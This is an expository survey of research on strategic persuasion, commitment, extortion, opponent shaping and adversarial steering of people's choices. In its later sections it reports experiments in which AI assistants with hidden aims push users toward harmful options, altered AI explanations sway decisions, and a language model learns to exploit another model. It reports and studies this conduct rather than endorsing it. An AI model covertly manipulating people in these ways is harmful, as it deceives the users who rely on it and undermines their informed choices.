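An outright lie can succeed if the target is wrong about what the speaker wants. If the homeowner thinks the roofer is a family friend with no interest in a bigger job, he can report 38% damage when he found 26%, and she will replace 38% of the roof.

The target doesn't have to be naive for this to work. Suppose the judge thinks that most prosecutors report the truth and a few accuse everybody. Because the honest prosecutors accuse only guilty defendants, an accusation is evidence of guilt, and the judge can't tell when it comes from a liar. She should convict as long as, before hearing the accusation, she put the chance that this prosecutor is a liar at 3/7 or less. At exactly 3/7, an accusation is as informative as a flag in the original example.

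A liar gradually loses this protection. Suppose the judge starts out 10% sure that a new prosecutor is a liar. Honest prosecutors accuse 30% of defendants and liars accuse all of them, so each accusation multiplies the odds that he is a liar by about 3.3. Her suspicion rises to 27% after one accusation and 55% after two. She convicts the first two defendants and acquits the third, even if she never finds out who was guilty. To be believed for longer, he would have to clear some defendants, much as the sender that passed as random in the ultimatum game had to raise one of its offers.

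*An Agent Framework for Manipulation Games* (Torres, 2021) proposes software characters that could plan deceptions. In the sample story, an officer named Aisha wants to recover an object that she hid in another officer's quarters, so she tells her commander about a threat and hides the fact that her source is unreliable. The commander believes her because her earlier reports were accurate, and decides to leave on a mission. The paper presents a design, parts of which nobody had yet programmed, so it doesn't test whether such a deception would work.

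### Language models as senders and receivers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play a numerical version of the roofer's game, sending nearly 40,000 messages in all. The models revealed much more than the theory predicts. On a scale where full disclosure scores 1 and babbling scores 0, they averaged 0.82 when the conflict of interest was 12 points, while the most informative equilibrium scores 0.18. (These averages leave out one model, Llama 3.3, which too often sent messages in the wrong format.)

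The models mostly reported the true value plus their own bias, like a roofer who always adds 12 to the true figure. The study concludes that this gains the sender nothing, because the receiver can subtract the 12. That applies to the study's receiver, a statistical procedure fitted to the model's messages and the true values behind them. A homeowner hiring the roofer for the first time has no such record, and he gets exactly what he wants if she takes his figure at face value.

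Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When told how many ranges to use, the models that reason before answering named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the others almost never did. The reasoning models could therefore often work out the strategic answer, but didn't use it without a hint.

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has language models play both roles in ordinary language. In one game, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong. An employer gains 1 point from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from any hire. The professor does best by recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones, so that the employer hires two-thirds of all students. The other games are the prosecutor's game and one in which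 police announce where they are patrolling.

A search program looked for better instructions for each player in turn, for example on the tone of the letters. To imitate commitment, the researchers showed the employer the instructions that the professor was following. In a simplified version that reduced each letter to "recommend" or "don't recommend", a player could gain only about 0.1 by changing strategy after ten rounds of search, so the result was close to the equilibrium. The professor learned to describe strong students accurately and some weak ones as strong.

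The researchers also compared models with and without safety training. Those with it always converged on describing strong students as strong, guilty defendants as guilty and patrolled roads as patrolled, while a model without it sometimes didn't. They take this as a sign that safety training promotes honesty. But the sender benefits from the truth in all of these cases, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the training makes models honest when the truth would hurt the sender.

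Removing the simulated commitment barely changed how often the senders lied, although in theory commitment should matter a great deal. Li and colleagues suggest that concern for reputation can replace commitment. Alternatively, a few extra lines in a prompt may never have given the employer much reason to trust the letters.

When the same two players met repeatedly and remembered earlier rounds, the sender began honestly, then learned that it could gain by lying, and then lied less after the receiver retaliated by ignoring it. Lin and colleagues argue that persuasion over a long period is a form of bargaining, because the receiver can always threaten to ignore the sender. They tested this with OpenAI's o3. In an earlier check on problems with known solutions, o3's answers had a correlation of 0.89 with the theory, compared with 0.28 to 0.49 for three models that don't reason before answering.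 When one player always made the proposals, that player took 0.66 of a possible 0.67. When the players alternated, the proposer's average fell to 0.49. This suggests that much of the sender's power comes from making the first offer, and only part of it from knowing more. The researchers had told o3 to be rational and self-interested, so the results are evidence about its calculations, not about how it would normally behave.

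Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, studied a setting closer to everyday argument, in which one model tried to shift another's view of a controversial claim, measured on a 1-to-7 scale. The best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved a small Llama model by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 over three rounds. Training a much smaller persuader by trial and error raised the shift it produced over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points.

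The choice of receiver made an even bigger difference. DeepSeek-R1 moved a small Mistral model by 1.48 points with a single message, over six times as far as it had moved Llama. Even the small sender, before any training, moved Mistral by 1.21 points. Testing a model against a single receiver can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of its persuasiveness.

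## How can a modeller steer a target through incentives, commitments and learning?

A modeller can change a target's choice by changing what the target gains from each option, without telling it anything. The most direct way is to pay the target for choosing a particular option. A modeller can also commit to acting in a certain way. If the target learns from experience, the modeller can influence what it learns.

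### Paying for a different plan

*Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives the example of parents whose child goes to the park after school and stays there. The parents can't make him come home, but they can offer rewards along the way, such as snack money or extra television. Zhang and Parkes call this *policy teaching*.

Let R(s) be the reward the child gets from being in place s. The parents add a payment Δ(s), which can't be negative, and the child then chooses the route with the highest total R + Δ. The payments he collects on that route can't add up to more than the parents' budget.

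If the parents know R and want the child to take a particular route, a standard method can quickly find payments that lead him to take it. But Zhang and Parkes proved that finding the best route the parents can afford is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their program took 4 to 7 minutes on a map with 20 places. In their simulations, the parents could rarely afford to bring the child straight home, but they could afford to bring him home after a visit to the park.

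Parents usually don't know R and can't learn enough about it just by watching the child. Multiplying all his rewards by ten wouldn't change his route, but the same snack money would then matter a tenth as much to him.

The parents therefore have to experiment. They pick a reward function that fits everything the child has done so far, calculate the payments that would work if it were correct, and offer them. If he doesn't do what it predicted, they can rule out that reward function and others close to it. For example, if he turns down an offer of 4 to leave the park and later accepts 6, the park is worth between 4 and 6 more to him than home. The parents stop when none of the remaining reward functions would allow a better result than the best they have had so far. In simulations with up to 16 places, the most efficient way of choosing which reward function to try took fewer than 7 rounds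 on average.

*Incentive Decision Processes* (2012) points out that a payer who mainly wants to keep costs down may not need to know the target's rewards exactly. If a child comes home when paid 6, it may not be worth finding out whether he would have come for 5.

The method assumes that the child's beliefs are correct and that the parents know everything about his situation except his rewards. If he stays in the park because he thinks nobody is at home, his parents will waste money on rewards, like the café owner who offered a discount instead of putting up a sign. It also assumes that he doesn't think about future offers. A child who noticed that refusing leads to better offers would refuse more often. Zhang and Parkes leave that case to later work.

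### Committing first

A modeller can sometimes change a target's choice without paying it, by fixing its own future actions in a way the target can see. Suppose a bakery decides each night whether to bake bread or cakes for the next day, and the café next door decides whether to open that morning or afternoon. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The café does well only if it opens in the morning on bread days or in the afternoon on cake days. The bakery earns 1 more from bread than from cakes, and 2 more if the café is shut in the morning, because the bakery then gets the breakfast customers.

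In the table, the first number is the bakery's payoff and the second is the café's.

| | Café opens in the morning | Café opens in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery bakes bread | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bakery bakes cakes | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The bakery earns more from bread whatever the café does. The café can work this out, so it opens in the morning. This pair of choices is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the bakery a payoff of 2 and the café a payoff of 1.

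If the bakery instead commits to baking cakes every day, the café will open in the afternoon. The bakery then earns 3, and the café still earns 1. The bakery can do better still by committing to toss a coin each night. The café now expects 0.5 whenever it opens, and if it settles the tie in the bakery's favour, the bakery earns 3.5 on average and the café 0.5. (A bakery that doesn't want to rely on the tie can bake cakes on 51% of days and earn 3.49.)

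Economists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which the *leader* commits to a policy and the *follower* plays a best response. The *Stackelberg value*, here 3.5, is the most the leader can earn. Deng, Schneider and Sivan note in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that this value is at least as high as the leader's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, and often higher.

The bakery does best by giving the café only just enough reason to go along, as the prosecutor did when he designed his test around the judge's threshold for convicting. Like the prosecutor's plan, this one can fail if the bakery is slightly wrong about its target. If the café really earns 1.2 on bread mornings, a coin toss gives it 0.6 for opening in the morning and 0.5 for the afternoon, so it will open in the morning. The bakery will then earn 1.5, less than it earned with no commitment. A café that understood this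 might exaggerate its morning takings.

The café also has to believe the commitment. Each night, the bakery could earn 1 more by breaking its word and baking bread. If the café expects this, both return to the original equilibrium.

### Extortion in repeated games

When two players meet many times, one can commit to a rule for responding to the other. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two players who meet only once will both defect.

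Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force an unfair relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other does. For example, Xenia may want her average gain to be three times Yusuf's, where a player's gain is their score minus 1 point. After each round, she subtracts three times his gain from hers and divides the result by 26. Her probability of cooperating next is this number plus 1 if she has just cooperated, or the number itself if she has just defected.

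| Last round | Xenia's gain − 3 × Yusuf's gain | Probability that Xenia cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| Only Xenia cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Only Yusuf cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 27% |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0% |

Over a long game, the adjustments have to average zero. Otherwise, Xenia would cooperate more often in "next" rounds than in "last" rounds, and these are the same rounds shifted by one. The middle column therefore also averages zero, which means that

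Xenia's score − 1 = 3 × (Yusuf's score − 1)

If Yusuf always defects, both get 1 point a round. If he always cooperates, Xenia defects 36% of the time. She then averages 3.73 points and he averages 1.91, the most he can get against her rule. Two players who always cooperated would get 3 each.

Replacing the 3 in the rule with a 1 makes the relation fair. *Tit-for-tat*, which copies the other player's last move, is one such rule. Xenia can also hold Yusuf's average at any level from 1 to 3. For example, if she cooperates with probability 75%, 25%, 50% and 25% after the four outcomes in the table, he averages exactly 2 whatever he does. Press and Dyson point out that she could reward him for any pattern in his moves by slowly switching between rules that fix his average at different levels. This would work much like the parents' payments, except that the points come from the game.

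Extortion works well on a target that adjusts its strategy in small steps to raise its own score and doesn't consider why the other player behaves that way. Press and Dyson found that such a target always reached the outcome that was best for the extortioner in their simulations, but they didn't prove that this must happen.

A target that understands the rule may refuse to cooperate. Yusuf loses 0.91 points a round by defecting, but Xenia loses 2.73. If she is watching and can change her rule, she may offer him a better deal, so refusing makes sense for the same reason as turning down a low offer in the ultimatum game. But if Xenia has fixed her rule and "gone to lunch", in Press and Dyson's phrase, he loses points by refusing and gains nothing. Extortion therefore works best on a target that either can't tell it is being extorted or can see that the extortioner won't reconsider.

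The experiment in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* fits this account. People played against computer programs that used extortionate or generous rules of this type. The extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

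### Exploiting a learning algorithm

The bakery may not need to announce its commitment if the café learns from experience. It can bake cakes on 51% of days and wait for the café to discover that afternoons pay better.

Deng and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a leader who plays the same mix of actions for long enough can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value against any *no-regret* learner. Regret is the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

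In some games, the leader can earn more than this by changing its behaviour partway through. The table below is a version of the example in Deng and colleagues. The leader chooses the row, the learner chooses the column, and the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play bottom while the learner plays right. But a learner who expects bottom will play middle, and the leader can't earn more than 0 by committing to any mix.

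Suppose the learner uses fictitious play, always picking the action that would have earned the most so far. Several popular learning algorithms do roughly this, and Deng and colleagues call them *mean-based*. The leader plays top for 500 rounds, and the learner settles on left. After those rounds, left would have earned a total of 50, middle −500 and right 0. The leader then plays bottom for another 500 rounds. Left's total falls to zero within 50 rounds. Middle is now the best reply, but its total takes 500 rounds to climb back to zero. For the remaining 450 rounds, right has the highest total, so the learner plays right and the leader earns 2 each time. This gives the leader 900 points, an average of 0.9 a round over the 1,000 rounds.

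The learner bases its choices on these three totals, and the leader's moves determine all of them. The leader can therefore predict these choices from the learner's payoffs and the history of the game, and can also choose much of that history.

By the usual measure, the learner has no regret. It earned 0 overall, and it would also have earned 0 by always playing middle or always playing right. By a stricter measure, *swap regret*, a learner has regret if it could have earned more by replacing one of its actions with another in every round where it chose that action. Here, the leader played bottom in all 450 rounds in which the learner played right, so playing middle in those rounds would have earned the learner 450 points.

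Deng and colleagues proved that a leader can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. If the learner sometimes played right, right must have been at least roughly a best response to the leader's mix of moves in the rounds when the learner played it, or the learner would have swap regret. The Stackelberg value is the most a leader can earn from any mix when the follower best-responds to it, so the leader can't have averaged more than that in those rounds. The same holds for every other action.

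A no-regret learner with only two actions also has no swap regret, so this trick wouldn't work on the café if it used a no-regret algorithm. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that, with more actions, every algorithm without low swap regret can be exploited in some game.

According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), this protection can take a very long time to remove the leader's advantage, and it requires stronger conditions in games with hidden types or several moves in sequence. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) reports that insisting on no swap regret can lower the learner's own reward. The protection also only limits the leader to what it could have won by commitment, so the café still earns 0.5 instead of 1.

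### Shaping how another agent learns

In larger games, nobody can work out the best sequence of moves by hand, so opponent shaping tries to learn it. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the first methods, LOLA.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be the rewards they can expect. A *naive* learner treats the other agent as fixed and changes θ₁ in the direction that increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA instead tries to increase

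V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the other agent's expected next learning step. LOLA assumes that the other agent is naive, so Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of its steps. If each policy is a single number, LOLA changes θ₁ in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

The first term is the naive update. In the second term, the last factor measures how a change in agent 1's policy affects what agent 2 learns, and ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 gains from the resulting change in agent 2's policy.

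Suppose a man does his neighbour a favour with probability θ₂ each day, and she returns each favour with probability θ₁. Each favour takes 1 from the giver's reward and adds 3 to the receiver's. Her expected reward is V₁ = θ₂(3 − θ₁), and his is V₂ = θ₂(3θ₁ − 1). If both probabilities are 0.5, the first term is −0.5, so a naive learner in her place would return fewer favours. The second term is η × 2.5 × 3, or 0.75 if η is 0.1. The total is 0.25, so a LOLA learner would return more favours, because this teaches him to do more favours for her.

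In 2017, Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −2. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, so they defected almost all the time. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and usually learned something like tit-for-tat. When a LOLA learner played a naive one, the LOLA learner scored −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than learners in naive pairs, but the LOLA learner gained more.

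These agents had direct access to each other's parameters, which they would rarely have in practice. In a harder game, two agents collected red and blue coins, and each lost points when the other took a coin of its colour. Naive learners took coins of either colour. LOLA learners took their own colour about 80% of the time when they could see each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer those parameters from behaviour.

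LOLA's assumption that the other agent is naive also causes problems when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt to the other's shaping. A more sophisticated learner that expects to meet LOLA doesn't necessarily do better. When Foerster and colleagues tried this, both agents scored lower than two ordinary LOLA learners.

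Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to get a similar effect. Reinforcement learning often uses an action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average in that situation. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage A₁ with

A₁ + c × (sum of agent 1's past advantages) × A₂

where A₂ is agent 2's advantage from the same moves, c is a positive constant, and older advantages count for less. If the past has gone well for agent 1, it becomes more likely to take actions that help agent 2. If it has gone badly, it becomes less likely to do so.

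Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2, and c is 0.2. If agent 1's past advantages sum to 2, the new advantage is −1 + 0.2 × 2 × 3 = 0.2, so agent 1 learns to cooperate more. If they sum to −2, the new advantage is −2.2, so agent 1 learns to cooperate less. Duque and colleagues proved that earlier shaping methods implicitly make the same adjustment, and reported better cooperation and resistance to exploitation with less computation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the version for several players, which adds one such term for each other player.

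### Shaping language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model, the shaper, can influence how another, the target, learns. Both were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They played repeated games in which each move was a single word or letter. The target learned after every 20 rounds, using only those rounds. The shaper saw a running count of all the outcomes and learned only after 100 rounds, from its total reward. It could therefore learn that a move that lost it points now would gain it more after the target's next update.

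The first three games in the table tested exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff of 3, and a lone defector got 4. In chicken, each player wants the other to swerve, and both lose heavily if neither does. The last two games tested cooperation. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together. A player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, but either player can catch a hare alone for a smaller payoff. The altered prisoner's dilemma raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left everything else unchanged.

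| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Altered prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The scores are averages per round after training. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first reduced its cooperation, then held it steady long enough to keep the target cooperating, then reduced it again. It did about as well against targets that began by cooperating 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. A naive learner given extra information about earlier rounds didn't get the same results, so the shaper seems to have needed experience of how the target changed between updates.

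The target's 0.10 is surprisingly low, because it could have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting. A no-regret learner wouldn't have earned so little. In this version of the game, defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so each round of cooperation adds 1 to a learner's regret. A no-regret learner would therefore soon almost stop cooperating, and the shaper would earn about 1 a round at most. The target may have defected too rarely during training to learn that defecting earned more.

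Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one kind of small, slowly updated model, and didn't let it reason in writing or talk to the other player. Their result is good evidence that this kind of model is easy to exploit, but weaker evidence about others. The method also requires a target that keeps training on its interactions with the shaper. An agent with fixed parameters could still adapt to what it reads during a conversation, but the experiment didn't test that.

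### What decides between cooperation and exploitation

The shaper treated the target differently in the two versions of the prisoner's dilemma because its own goals differed, while the target's payoffs stayed the same. It taught the target to cooperate in both versions, but then defected when it gained most from exploiting the target and cooperated when it gained most from mutual cooperation. In the cooperative version, the target earned nearly three times as much as it would have with another naive learner.

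To teach cooperation, a shaper has to make its own cooperation depend on what the target does. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. The shaper's best move is then to cooperate even when the target defects, so the target has no reason to cooperate. At the new equilibrium, the shaper cooperates and the target exploits it.

How much the target gets also depends on how little it will accept. The man in the favours example will learn to do more favours as long as his neighbour returns more than a third of them. If she returns every favour, both eventually earn 2 a day. But if she is patient and returns just over a third, he will still learn to do a favour every day, and she will earn almost 2.67 while he earns almost nothing. He could get a better deal by refusing to do favours until she returned more of them, provided she noticed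 and cared about losing his favours.

A target can also protect itself so thoroughly that it rules out cooperation. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 3 a round. But regret is measured against the 4 a round that the player would have earned by defecting if the partner had kept cooperating, when in fact the partner would have started defecting too. A no-regret learner ignores this response and ends up defecting, so it avoids the extortioner's trap but also loses the partner's cooperation. To tell an extortioner from a tit-for-tat partner, it would have to model how the other player responds to it.

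## What have experiments on steering people found?

The leader who exploited a fictitious-play learner could plan every move because it knew the learner's rule. Nobody knows such a rule for people, but researchers can fit a model to records of people's choices and then search for the rewards that would push the model's choices in a chosen direction.

### Steering with a fitted model

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, studied steering with a very simple task. A player chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, a smiley face means the player has won a cent, and a sad face means they haven't. The researchers picked one square as the target and tried to make players prefer it.

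The researchers first trained a small neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played under ordinary conditions, to predict a player's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to decide before each choice which squares would give a reward. The adversary earned a point whenever the network chose the target square. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, so it couldn't reward only the target. It practised on the network because learning from real people would have taken far too many games.

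Finally, 157 new people played against the adversary. As each person played, the network updated its prediction of their next choice, and the adversary used that prediction to place the rewards. On average, these players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% when the adversary played against the network, so the adversary was somewhat less effective against people.

A player sees a reward only by choosing the square that carries it. In simulated games, the adversary put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Once a player had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing it. It also rewarded the target less often, to save rewards for later, and more often for a while if the player strayed. Players who tended to alternate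 would try the other square once, win nothing and go back, so the adversary put a reward on that square just after they left it.

This could succeed even if the players were rational. Suppose someone chooses the target 70 times and wins 20 cents, and chooses the other square 30 times and wins 3. In their experience, the target pays 29% of the time and the other square 10%, so preferring the target is reasonable. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would expect to find half of the 50 rewards, or 25 cents. Being steered therefore costs this player only 2 cents. The 70% measures how far the adversary moved people's choices, not how much it hurt them.

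The second experiment changed what people saw instead of what they earned. Players had to press the space bar for a common "go" signal and hold back for a rare "no-go" signal, which made up 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the timing of the no-go signals and received no data on how players were responding. The 139 people who faced its schedule made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the signals in random order. It placed more of the no-go signals towards the end, when people slip more often, but spread them out enough that people didn't stay alert for them.

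The third was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor gets 20 units and can send some to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee chooses how much of it to return. The adversary played the trustee. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that made random repayments.

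Another version, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, left a smaller gap between them than the random trustee did. For example, if the investor keeps 10 units and sends 10, the trustee receives 30, and returning 10 leaves both with 20. This version also repaid small investments generously in the early rounds, because an investor who sends very little ends up ahead whatever the trustee returns. The researchers changed only the adversary's goal, using the same model of people to exploit them in one case and treat them fairly in the other.

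### How much depends on the model

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard rule that raises its estimate of an option after a reward and lowers it when no reward comes. That adversary got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the network fitted to people to choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained for people got Q-learners to choose the target 55.2% of the time. Most of the steering therefore depended on having a model of the right target, although an adversary with the wrong model still had a slight effect.

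Dan and Loewenstein (2019) introduced the two-square task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which launched a competition to test whether quantitative models of choice steer people better than the qualitative principles psychologists usually rely on. According to *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, the organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, each paired with a single algorithm. One entry, RaCaS, used people's attraction to patterns. A player who kept choosing the target got rewards in a regular sequence with slowly lengthening gaps. Choosing the other side interrupted the sequence and at first brought no reward.

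Dan, Loewenstein and their colleague Ori Plonsky later reported that a schedule designed with a quantitative model had done best. This supports the idea that a fitted model can be used to engineer people's choices, at least when they make a hundred choices between two squares with almost nothing at stake.

George, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Attractor Inversion*, examined how this kind of steering affects a player over time. They fitted networks with only four internal units to people's choices in the two-option and go/no-go tasks, then calculated where the tendency to choose an option would settle if the same thing kept happening. When the option repeatedly gave no reward, the tendency settled at −0.24 under ordinary rewards and +1.11 under an adversary's. If these values are log-odds, they correspond to probabilities of 44% and 75%, which would mean that a steered player keeps choosing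 an option most of the time even while it gives no reward.

George and colleagues also report that a player's resting point beforehand predicts their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. This would be useful to anyone choosing whom to steer or protect. But if susceptibility means how far the resting point moves, a slope near −1 would also appear if everybody ended up in roughly the same place, because those who started furthest from it would have moved the most without being any easier to influence.

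### Explanations designed for their effect

Many people now make decisions with advice from software. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) kept the advice the same and changed only the explanation that came with it.

Participants did one of four tasks, such as judging whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant will reoffend. An AI gave them its prediction and a score for how much each fact about the person had supposedly contributed to it. For each task, the researchers trained a small network on the decisions of 42 to 80 people to predict how someone would decide given the facts, the AI's prediction and the scores. The networks were right between 65% and 79% of the time.

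They then replaced the real scores with ones chosen to make a particular decision more likely. The new scores had to add up to support for the AI's prediction, but they otherwise started from random numbers and had nothing to do with how the AI had reached it. In one test, the researchers tried to make people more biased, for example by leading them to judge that men earn more than $50,000 and women don't. They used two measures to compare error rates between two groups in each task. On one measure, the error rates became significantly more unequal in three tasks, with weaker evidence of the same change in the fourth.

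Another test used false explanations to try to make people rely on the AI when it was probably right and overrule it when it was probably wrong. People made more accurate decisions with these explanations than with the usual ones in three of the four tasks. The exception was spotting toxic text, which people already did well.

Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the real ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't detect the manipulation. But the groups had 46 to 92 members, and nobody asked them directly whether they suspected tampering with the scores. People looking for tampering might be more likely to notice it.

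### Conversations with a hidden aim

A language model can steer people without a separate model of their choices, because it can respond to whatever they write. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either money, such as what to buy, or emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant.

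One version of the assistant tried to help the user. Another had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option. A third had the same kind of aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| Change after the conversation | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
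| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for the first row, 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim. These would reduce the gap from 33 percentage points to 26.5, which is still large.

Telling the model what to achieve was enough to produce these outcomes, and adding the list of tactics made almost no difference to them. The tactics did make the manipulation easier to spot. In the money scenarios, 29% of the people who used the assistant with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the assistant with only the hidden aim and none for the helpful assistant. Even so, more than three-quarters of those who used either manipulative assistant in these scenarios called it helpful.

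These comparisons combine two effects. People with the manipulative assistant got bad advice and also missed the good advice the other group received. No group went without an assistant, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The decisions were also imaginary, so trusting the assistant had no real consequences.

Google DeepMind ran a much larger test of its own Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques such as guilt, fear or false urgency. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate, and that was told not to deceive. A control group read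 cards that argued for one side.

Afterwards, the researchers recorded people's opinions and actions. In the investment study, for example, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a $1 bonus that seemed real on their plan. The conversations had the most effect on investment, less on policy and the least on health. For investment, both versions of the model changed more opinions and led more people to stake the bonus than the cards did. For health, only the version with manipulative instructions reversed more opinions than the cards, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions people already held.

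Part of this pattern may come from the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, leaving the model less room to do better. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because of its built-in safety rules.

In the policy conversations, where the researchers checked every reply, the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of replies when instructed to and 8.8% when not. The additional manipulation had no detectable effect on people's opinions or actions in these conversations. People tended to change their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned other groups. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

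Results also differed by country, mostly between India and the other two. Indian participants were more willing to act on their views about health and policy, for example by signing a petition, although the conversations strengthened their opinions less. A test in one country, or of opinions alone, could therefore give the wrong idea of how a model would affect people in other countries or their willingness to act.

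The design compares a conversation with a set of cards, so it can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of having someone answer your questions. Akbulut and colleagues recognise this and call what they measured "persuasive efficacy".

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at changing minds. Participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

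The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Professional canvassers and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants fell in between. The debaters helped to choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group persuaded people, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

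| Persuader | Average shift, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted people by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. No individual persuader was reliably better than the AI.

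For the coaching, 43 debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved too little to rule out chance.

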